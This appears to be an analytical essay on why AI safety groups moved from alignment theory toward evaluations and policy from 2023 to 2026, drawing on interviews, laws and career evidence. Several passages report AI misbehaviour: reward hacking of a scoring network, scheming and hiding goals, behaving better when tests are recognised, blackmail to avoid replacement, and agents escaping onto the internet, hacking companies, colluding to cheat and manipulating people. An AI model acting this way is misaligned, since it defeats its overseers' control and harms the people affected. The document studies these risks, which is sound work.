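Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, never seems to have had the kind of faith that MIRI lost. In February 2023, three months before his organisation published its statement on extinction, his *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (Hendrycks, 2023) advised researchers to stop looking for a "monolithic solution". He wanted several lines of work that would each remove some of the risk, and did not see alignment as a problem that a mathematician like Henri Poincaré might solve alone.

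One of Hendrycks's examples is an agent trained to earn high scores from a second network that evaluates its behaviour. The agent may find mistakes in the scoring and exploit them. Researchers can make the scoring network harder to exploit, or they can watch for the odd behaviour that exploitation produces and switch the agent to a more cautious policy. Neither method solves alignment, but both make an accident less likely. Hendrycks's list also included better institutions, so he could take up policy work without first losing faith in technical research.

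Beth Barnes, who founded METR, put the chance of things going broadly well at about 50% in a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She had originally seen evaluations as part of a system that would keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1%, which might mean less than 0.1% for any single release. By 2025 she thought it might be more realistic to aim to cut the risk from, say, 30% to 20%. She attributed the change to short timelines and to how little was getting done on safety, and did not say that alignment research had failed.

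In fact, she wanted more of it. She had worked on debate and similar ways of helping people judge answers they could not check alone, and she regretted that so few others worked on them. She thought interpretability was somewhat overrated given how much had gone into it, but she praised Redwood Research and wanted more alignment work outside the companies.

Barnes also gave a reason for doing evaluations that assumes alignment research can succeed. Some researchers say they need the newest models because better models make their research much faster. If so, most of the valuable research will happen later, with models that do not exist yet, and the best thing now may be to secure as much time as possible for that period. She thought this might be a reason to work on evaluations. Her broader reason, in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, is that people cannot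 even agree on what current models can do.

Barnes's public statements became starker in 2026. Haggstrom (2026), in *The situation we are in*, quotes her as saying that the experts are "not" on top of the problem. She said that developers had not mastered the basics, such as getting models to respect what users want, let alone controlling superhuman AI. But she had been running evaluations for about four years by then, so these remarks are poor evidence of why she started.

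Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, studies scheming, which he defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers do not share. He expects it to arise when developers train AI on very long tasks. For example, an AI told to cure cancer would repeatedly find that money and computing power help, so training would reward it for getting them. It might come to want them for their own sake. Once its goals conflicted with its developers' goals, it would often make sense for the AI to hide its own.

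In December 2025, Hobbhahn discussed with 80,000 Hours an attempt by Apollo and OpenAI to train models not to scheme. The models schemed much less afterwards, but they did not stop. They were also becoming better at recognising tests, and they tended to scheme less when they thought they were being tested, so some of the improvement may exist only during testing.

Hobbhahn sees this difficulty as a reason for more research. He said the best time to start a very large research programme on scheming was immediately. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the time left as perhaps one to three years before models become too opaque to study well. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* describes Apollo as trying to solve alignment. Apollo runs tests partly to collect examples of a problem it wants to fix.

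These interviews are imperfect evidence, because Barnes and Hobbhahn gave them about two years or more after starting their organisations, when both were trying to hire researchers and had a reason not to call research hopeless. Still, what all three leaders did is consistent with what they said. CAIS kept its research programme, and Apollo worked on reducing scheming as well as measuring it.

### Were MIRI's conclusions too strong?

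MIRI's critics mostly accepted that alignment was unsolved. They doubted that anyone could know so far ahead how hard it would be.

The reader who thought that a solution might take less than ten years also had an explanation for the lack of progress. When everyone in a field shares a wrong assumption, a problem can look impossible until somebody drops the assumption. In the late nineteenth century, physicists were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that even Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never gave it up, including after Einstein had published.

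The reader suspected that MIRI had made such a mistake in its own basic concepts and had then concluded from its failure that other people's efforts were doomed too. On this view, the remedy is to support more people who start from different assumptions. A general turn to policy could discourage them.

This is a fair criticism of how much MIRI inferred from its own experience, especially since Soares could not say why the project had failed. But the history of physics is a biased sample. People remember Einstein because he succeeded, and they rarely cite researchers who spent their lives on a problem that stayed unsolved. MIRI also agreed that a breakthrough might come from somewhere unexpected, but it did not want to rely on one.

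The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* shares much of MIRI's diagnosis. It argues that far fewer people work on alignment than outsiders assume and that existing research is not on track, but it calls the problem solvable. If the field is failing mainly from neglect, the natural response is to add researchers. So even deep pessimism about the state of alignment research leads to policy work only when combined with a belief that more researchers would not help much.

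Another commenter worried that MIRI could lose credibility by telling the public that alignment is extremely hard. Alignment might then appear to go well for a few years, either because the progress was real or because most people could not tell that it was illusory. In both cases, MIRI and its allies could lose so much trust that nobody would listen to their other warnings.

MIRI's side replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turns out to be wrong, people should trust it less and trust the groups that got it right more. It also pointed out that its case did not rest on difficulty alone. A policymaker can check fairly easily that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but establishing that a solution is generations away is much harder. Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's view, and some staff were much more optimistic than Soares.

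MIRI was also reluctant to talk more about people misusing AI. If politicians believe that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to use it, they have a reason to build it first.

These replies address the risk to MIRI's own reputation better than the risk to everyone else's. A commenter who had argued with MIRI since 2011 noted that a mistake in such a large campaign could discredit everybody who wants a pause. The commenter put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of catastrophe if alignment succeeds also at about 50%, for a total of about 75%. This total includes futures that lose most of their value without human extinction. The commenter considered these odds more than enough to justify a pause, so a campaigner can argue for one without claiming to know that alignment is nearly impossible.

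### More hope in 2025 and 2026

The situation the commenter worried about soon arose. By the end of 2025, several prominent researchers thought alignment was going better than they had expected.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he was more optimistic than ever. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) bases this optimism mainly on automated audits. In these audits, one model tries to get the tested model to misbehave in a given scenario, such as facing an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people. Another model then judges the transcript. The Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better on these audits than those from May. Some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced, but this kind of behaviour fell to almost zero in Anthropic's models after the company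 added some fairly simple training data.

The models might just have learned to recognise the audits. Leike's team found that some training data was making one model, Opus 4.5, more aware of tests, and removed that data. The model then recognised tests less often and behaved better, the opposite of what one would expect if its good behaviour depended on recognising them. This is useful evidence, though it concerns one model and comes from the company that makes it.

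Leike does not think these methods will be enough for superhuman AI. They work as long as people can read and understand what a model has done. In 2025 his team concentrated on tasks without clear right answers but made little progress on them. He hopes AI systems will do the remaining alignment research.

A reader objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a field run by copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate important results many times, which would catch random errors but not errors that every copy shares.

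Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, looked at much the same evidence and remained very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers current models fairly well aligned but still thinks training could produce a dangerously misaligned AI. He had described three ways this could happen in early 2024, and nearly two years later only one of them looked less likely to him.

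| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training that favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Extensive training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet |

The third possibility resembles Hobbhahn's account of scheming. An AI trained to run a company for a year would learn to gather resources and influence, and if it then pretended to be aligned, further training would not correct its goals. Hubinger argued that developers had not yet done enough training of this kind to know whether this would happen. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore weak evidence about the case that worries him most.

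Outside the companies, opinions moved further. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no more progress. He thought current models were more aligned than he had expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR AI and Redwood Research, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

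Garriga-Alonso rejects the idea that developers get only one attempt. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so he does not expect any single one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let developers fail many times and learn from it. He also thinks that models pick up an understanding of human values from the text they learn to predict. The steady progress of language models since 2022 fits his account better than it fits the example of Go, but progress may not stay gradual once AI does most of the research.

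His departure also complicates the lost-faith explanation. He left speculative alignment work because he had become hopeful, and anyone who thinks existing methods will be enough has the same reason to leave.

Optimism about solving the technical problem can even strengthen the case for policy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that basic methods for using AI to help people oversee stronger AI worked better than he had expected. He wrote that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated and the world invested heavily in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but only with regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the safety standard society accepts for nuclear reactors. If the risk depends that much on how hard companies try to make AI safe, a law that makes them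 try harder is very valuable.

Others changed their minds less. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work is 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time. It proposes at least doubling the field's growth rate and trying to gain more time. In August 2025, MIRI still held that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause extinction.

The most hopeful statements date from before the summer of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents at OpenAI began getting out onto the internet in May and hacked other companies in July. They write that groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that agents manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic.

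These events count against Leike's suggestion that developers could keep misalignment under control as they scaled up training. They do not show that his audit scores were wrong, because the audits had covered earlier models. Garriga-Alonso could answer that, as he predicted, the failures were survivable and developers can learn from them. The events do not settle the disagreement about whether developers would get a second attempt with a much more capable system.

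If changing views on difficulty had driven the whole shift, the new optimism should have slowed it or drawn people back to foundational research. There is little sign of that, but this is weak evidence, because most of the optimists were not among the people who had moved. Leike works at an AI company and Dalrymple at a government agency, while MIRI remained as pessimistic as before. Many people also want AI to slow down for reasons that do not depend on MIRI's view of alignment. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and presented this as a sign of unease about the pace.

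## The case that governments and AI companies created the demand

MIRI turned to policy in 2023 partly because the public responded well to its warnings. In February Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Both got a better reception than MIRI had expected. The article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and many readers who were new to the subject responded sensibly.

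Later that year, MIRI's chief executive took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from outside experts. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Senators and their staff listened and took notes, showing more interest than MIRI would have predicted at the start of the year.

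This suggests that demand could explain the shift even if nobody shortened their timelines or lost faith in alignment research. From 2023, officials and AI companies wanted tests of models, expert advice and draft rules, while officials had much less use for theorems about agents. Groups that could meet the demand gained access to models and some influence over decisions, and founders could see room for more such groups.

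### Summits and testing institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain turned the taskforce on advanced AI it had created earlier that year into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which later became the AI Security Institute. The US announced its own institute.

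The institutes were supposed to test models themselves, which few civil servants knew how to do. The British taskforce therefore turned to outsiders, naming ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety among its first partners in September 2023. It also recruited aggressively. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models. They say the British institute sent its own headhunters to California, paid technical staff far more than government usually does, and hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted the European AI Office to recruit the same way and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

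Governments both bought the independent groups' work and competed with them for staff. People who could test models had far more options for work than in 2022.

### Promises that depend on test results

AI companies created a longer-lasting need for tests with their voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In such a framework, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will look for them, and commits to particular safeguards if it finds them.

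For example, a company might promise much tighter security before releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone then has to test each new model for that ability. The company's own staff can do this, but finding the ability may delay a release, so an outsider's result is more credible. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and their commitments also covered outside evaluation.

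Companies still chose their own thresholds and could revise them. Legislators then made parts of this voluntary system mandatory. California's legislature stated in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies providing the most advanced general-purpose models. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply by other means, and the European Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026. The drafters expected the Code's safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies.

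The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most demanding testing requirements of these rules, though they apply only to companies that sign it. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must evaluate each serious risk with state-of-the-art methods and have independent outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own team. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

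The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

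To estimate roughly how much work this could create, suppose ten companies each release three non-exempt models a year, and outsiders test every model for the four risks that the Code specifies: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That makes 120 evaluations. If each takes a team 20 of the year's 220 working days, they would occupy about 11 teams. At five people per team, that is 55 people, slightly more than METR and Apollo Research together employed in September 2025. The exemption for similar models could greatly reduce this number.

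Under the Code, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may not proceed if it considers the risk unacceptable. Outside evaluators cannot overrule a decision that the risk is acceptable, but the company must explain its decision to the AI Office, include available reports from the evaluators, and state whether their input affected the decision.

SB 53 requires much less testing. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before or at release, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and report how far outside evaluators took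 part, though it may report that none did.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, so a company that claims an outside test it never had could violate it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could announce that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The law requires companies to publish a justification for any material change, but it doesn't require the justification to be good.

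New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. ARI notes that the version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after securing amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Like that law, it now relies mainly on companies disclosing what they do.

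### Washington changes direction

US federal interest in safety testing fell before it rose. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CIO Dive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised at the time that standards would no longer limit innovators. But the centre kept its testing role. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

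On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government and selected partners up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the order ruled out compulsory licensing. It exempted models that anyone can download, and secret benchmarks of hacking ability would determine which other models it covered. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

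Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said companies could not really refuse once the White House saw a risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its best models offline.

People inside the AI companies also asked for more government involvement. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposed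 a general pause but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Trump chose voluntary commitments, and on 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

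Congress was considering giving evaluators legal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law, and Trump had opposed federal legislation as recently as September.

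Meanwhile, the US government's own testing centre was struggling. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to the White House informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money. If its findings stay secret, legislators and the public will have to rely more on tests by outsiders.

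### Which came first

The earliest evaluators began work before any law or summit prompted them to. Beth Barnes was running ARC's evaluation project, ARC Evals, in 2022, about a year before Anthropic published its framework. OpenAI and Anthropic were interested enough to work with the project early on, but ARC Evals also helped Anthropic write that framework, so it helped shape the promises that made evaluation necessary.

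Advocacy groups played a similar role in legislation. The California Legislature names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53. CAIS's Action Fund had co-sponsored its predecessor, SB 1047, and SaferAI helped with the EU's Code. But after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group of experts, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn that group's recommendations into law. CAIS, which publishes the newsletter, considered SB 53 weaker than SB 1047.

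The number of available evaluators can also limit what legislators demand. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits, but only from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay would give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. Under the EU's Code, a company can avoid outside testing if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Founding an evaluation group therefore makes stricter rules more practical and existing ones harder to avoid, even if the group never lobbies.

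In some cases, demand also clearly came first. METR (2025) released a free template for company safety frameworks, and based an older version on the third draft of the EU's Code. The British taskforce sought out ARC Evals before the Bletchley summit. In both cases, though, the group was already doing evaluations, so official demand expanded and influenced its work but did not turn a theory group into an evaluator.

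MIRI's pivot comes closer to being caused by demand. MIRI changed its main activity after finding a larger audience than it expected, and before 2023 it had published little about policy for officials to respond to. But it credits part of its new hope to the success of its own communications, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the *Bankless* interview and wrote the *TIME* article. MIRI also mentions Hinton's and Bengio's public warnings and the extinction statement that CAIS organised. Yudkowsky had already been warning about AI for about twenty years, so his arguments alone can't explain the new reception. The release of ChatGPT probably made people ready to listen, and MIRI found this out by speaking to them.

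Policy work in the United States continued through the federal retreat in 2025. Advocates got SB 53 passed that year, and ControlAI started briefing members of Congress. This counts against federal demand as the main cause of the shift, since American groups should then have lost interest in policy. It does not count against demand in general, because the EU finished its Code the same year and states were writing their own laws.

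The groups did much less to create demand in 2026. Duball attributes the pressure behind the September accord partly to a series of AI hacking incidents. The White House also had little sympathy for the established evaluators. According to Curi, some officials thought them too close to the leading companies, and critics attacked people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported AI safety work. Lobbying by these groups is therefore unlikely to have produced the accord. But the accord came too late to explain why groups moved or started in 2023. Commercial firms may also get much of the work, and the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, asked who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

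Governments and AI companies often did not pay for the work they wanted. METR refuses money from AI companies, so donors have paid for much of the testing that companies and officials wanted. Demand can explain why founders thought this work was worthwhile, but donors still had to decide to fund it.

Governments have also paid for foundational research. Canada and Germany may give LawZero several times what METR raised in the six months to August 2026, though LawZero's planned guardrail may have made its research easier for governments to support.

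## Which explanation fits which group

Donors paid for much of the evaluation and policy work, so their preferences are a fourth possible cause of the shift, alongside shorter timelines, lost faith in alignment research and demand from governments and companies. If they preferred this work to theory, groups could have moved toward it for the funding, without changing their minds about timelines or alignment research.

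All four explanations predict that evaluation and policy work would grow after 2022, so that growth doesn't distinguish between them. They differ in which groups they predict would shift to this work, when and where.

| Explanation | When a group should move | Where it should go | Who should stay | If the cause weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter timelines | Soon after its own forecasts shorten | Whatever pays off fastest, usually evaluations | Groups with long timelines or quick research plans | Fewer groups move |
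| Lost faith in alignment research | After its research disappoints | Campaigning or advice aimed at a halt | Groups that still expect results | People return to research |
| Donor preferences | After a grant, a refusal or the loss of a donor | Whatever donors will fund | Groups with a loyal donor | Groups shrink or change again |
| Government and company demand | After officials or companies ask for help | Evaluations and advice | Groups with nothing officials or companies want | Groups leave policy and testing |

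The demand explanation fits groups that help officials write rules they already want. It fits campaign groups less well, because a group campaigns when officials do not yet want what it proposes. Loss of faith in alignment does not explain evaluation work well. Someone who thinks nobody can align a powerful AI has little use for a test that shows developers what to fix, though the results might still frighten a government into stopping those developers.

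### Six groups compared

In the table below, "silent" means the public record has no good evidence either way. ARC is the group that stayed with foundational research.

| Group | Shorter timelines | Lost faith | Donor preferences | Government and company demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Supports weakly | Supports, except on the date | Silent | Supports |
| METR | Silent | Contradicts | Contradicts weakly | Supports for its growth, not its start |
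| Apollo Research | Silent | Contradicts | Contradicts weakly | Supports for its growth |
| Center for AI Safety | Silent | Contradicts | Silent | Silent |
| ControlAI | Silent | Silent | Silent | Contradicts |
| ARC | Contradicts | Supports | Silent | Contradicts |

MIRI's row looks like the strongest, but MIRI might well have changed direction in the early 2020s whatever happened to timelines or public opinion, because it had already done so every three to seven years. According to its 2024 strategy update, its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, community building around 2006, mathematical theory in 2013, engineering-heavy research in 2017 and policy in 2023.

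Loss of faith in alignment research does not fit METR or Apollo, whose leaders both wanted more of it. Beth Barnes's move into evaluations was also a smaller change than it looks. According to her METR staff biography, *Beth Barnes*, she had already evaluated oversight techniques at OpenAI and checked code-writing models there for misalignment before release. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she described METR's mission as making sure that dangerous AI does not take the world by surprise. METR mainly tested capabilities because the case that current models were safe rested on what they could not do, and she expected that it might have to test alignment later. Someone with long timelines and high hopes for alignment research could run evaluations for the same reason.

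The timing of grants suggests that donors did not prompt METR and Apollo to work on evaluations. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, lists no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from 2024 on, mostly from governments. Both groups were already at work by then. But ARC Evals had paid staff in 2023, so the dataset must either omit some grants or list them under another category.

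ControlAI is the clearest counterexample to the demand explanation. Its advisers had to write to legislators they had never met, and the British government rejected its bill. Demand explains testing and advice much better than it explains campaigning for a ban that governments have not asked for.

ARC and METR are a useful comparison because they were one organisation until 2023. The theorists knew as well as the evaluators did that companies were interested in testing and that forecast timelines had shortened, but they kept working on theory. Shorter timelines and demand therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two teams probably differed in their skills and in how valuable they thought a theoretical success would be.

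No row supports the donor explanation, perhaps only because donors rarely publish the applications they turn down. Redwood Research is a rough test of what happens when money falls. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $17.3 million in grants to Redwood in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. The 2022 total included $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November. By 2023 Redwood had a new research agenda, on preventing a misaligned AI from doing damage, but this was still technical work. Since a single grant can pay for several years, Redwood may not have felt much of a drop.

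In 2025, AI timeline forecasts lengthened, US federal interest in safety fell and several prominent researchers became more hopeful about alignment. Yet none of the five groups in the table that had taken up evaluations, policy or campaigning dropped that work. If a single cause had been driving the shift, its weakening should have had some effect, but if there were several, the others could have kept the shift going.

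### People who explained their moves

In September 2022, Thomas Kwa joined a small MIRI team that hoped to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Nate Soares loosely mentored the team. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa recalls that they usually picked a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it within days or months. They talked to Soares for about four hours a day, but only in one week out of six. Soares also withheld most of his ideas because he feared they could help companies build more capable AI.

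Kwa went part-time in March 2023 because he realised that the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. He wanted problems where he could tell whether he was making progress, and was most excited about interpretability and controlling misaligned AI. He did not conclude that alignment research was hopeless, and his profile, *Thomas Kwa*, lists empirical alignment projects between MIRI and his job at METR. Comparing only the start and end of his career, as a theorist and then an evaluator, could wrongly suggest that he had given up on technical solutions.

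Two of his teammates moved into other work. Peter Barnett stayed at MIRI but switched from technical alignment to technical governance, according to MIRI's *Peter Barnett*. Thomas Larsen left to found the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group. A disappointing year with the same mentor might explain why all three stopped doing that kind of theory, but not why they moved into three different kinds of work.

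Before Larsen joined the team, he, Wasil and Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) that many alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but they now thought about half should. Andrea Miotti, who later founded ControlAI, gave feedback on the essay.

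A reader called Linch objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI. On a naive calculation, that makes buying time 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so a person would have to be about 100 times better at it than at research. The calculation assumes that each campaigner can offset the work of only one developer. A law or company policy can slow thousands of developers at once, though most attempts to get one will achieve nothing.

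The essay appeared on 5 November 2022, more than three weeks before ChatGPT, so its argument cannot have been a response to the political interest that followed ChatGPT's release. But Larsen joined the MIRI team around January 2023 and moved into policy only later that year, according to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show. He may have needed both the belief that time was short and an audience in Washington before he made that move.

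Geoffrey Irving gives a reason that none of the four explanations covers. He left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK's AI Safety Institute, starting the following April. He intended to set technical research aside and advise on policy, because he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside a company, which had greater scale and better access to models. In *Reflections on AISI*, written about two years after he started, he calls that view "a bad take". He had come to think companies' safety teams try only a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent groups could try others.

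Irving was leaving for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research. It would pursue several approaches at once, since he did not think any one was very likely to work. As he planned this return to research, he still believed that technical safety research was progressing too slowly, which had been one of his reasons for leaving it to join the government.

*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, also discusses access. Its other argument is that much alignment research makes AI more capable and so brings dangerous systems closer. Someone who accepts this could leave alignment research because they think it does harm, even if they have long timelines and every confidence in the research.

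David Krueger, whose Cambridge laboratory trained the cheese-seeking agent, wrote in a profile from his time there, Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, that technical research was unlikely to play a decisive role. One reason he gave, in the December 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, is that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so no single developer has enough incentive to pay for it. This incentive problem would remain even if somebody solved alignment.

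Krueger spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has since called many of the methods "silly". He has also since founded Evitable to campaign against the race to superintelligence. In an interview with For Humanity (2026), he said the world had less than five years to change course. Shorter timelines may have added to his urgency, but they did not cause his doubts about research. Government demand can explain why the institute had a role for him, but not why he left to campaign.

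Other people left MIRI and kept working on alignment. Evan Hubinger wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that things were heating up, but that his beliefs about AI safety had not changed substantially and he would continue doing theory. Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team. In August, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and was returning to research, although he had not yet secured funding.

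A commenter on a MIRI newsletter (2024) described an attempt to raise money jointly for several former MIRI researchers. It raised relatively little, and the researchers mostly went back to applying separately. This is the best individual evidence that donors mattered, because these people had not lost faith in theory and could have done more of it with more money. It explains why theory stayed small, but nothing in these accounts suggests that a lack of grants pushed the researchers into policy.

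### What career surveys record

The largest surveys of careers in the field cover people who went through training programmes. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites this figure but warns that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than most programmes do. The figure also doesn't show what kind of work the alumni went into, because "AI safety" can mean theory, evaluations or lobbying.

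*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses responses from 123 alumni to a 2025 survey in which MATS asked where they were working, whether they had received funding, what they had published and how the programme had helped them. Participation was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to reply. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, one person reviewed more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Such profiles can show that someone changed fields but not why.

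A survey of people who stayed is more useful. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that working alignment researchers generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment. Doubt is therefore common among people who have not left, so lost faith can explain the shift only if those who left doubted more or thought extra effort would help less. The survey did not compare those who left with those who stayed.

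### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The reasons people emphasise for a move depend partly on their audience. In December 2025, when Apollo was recruiting researchers, Marius Hobbhahn talked about the need for a very large research programme on scheming. The following month, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its main reason was quickly growing market demand, which it thought would be hard to serve at scale as a nonprofit. Apollo had just raised money from investors and was building a product to monitor AI agents. Both reasons may well be sincere, but a reader who saw only the first announcement would classify Apollo differently from one who saw only the second. Nonprofits have a similar incentive to give reasons their donors will like.

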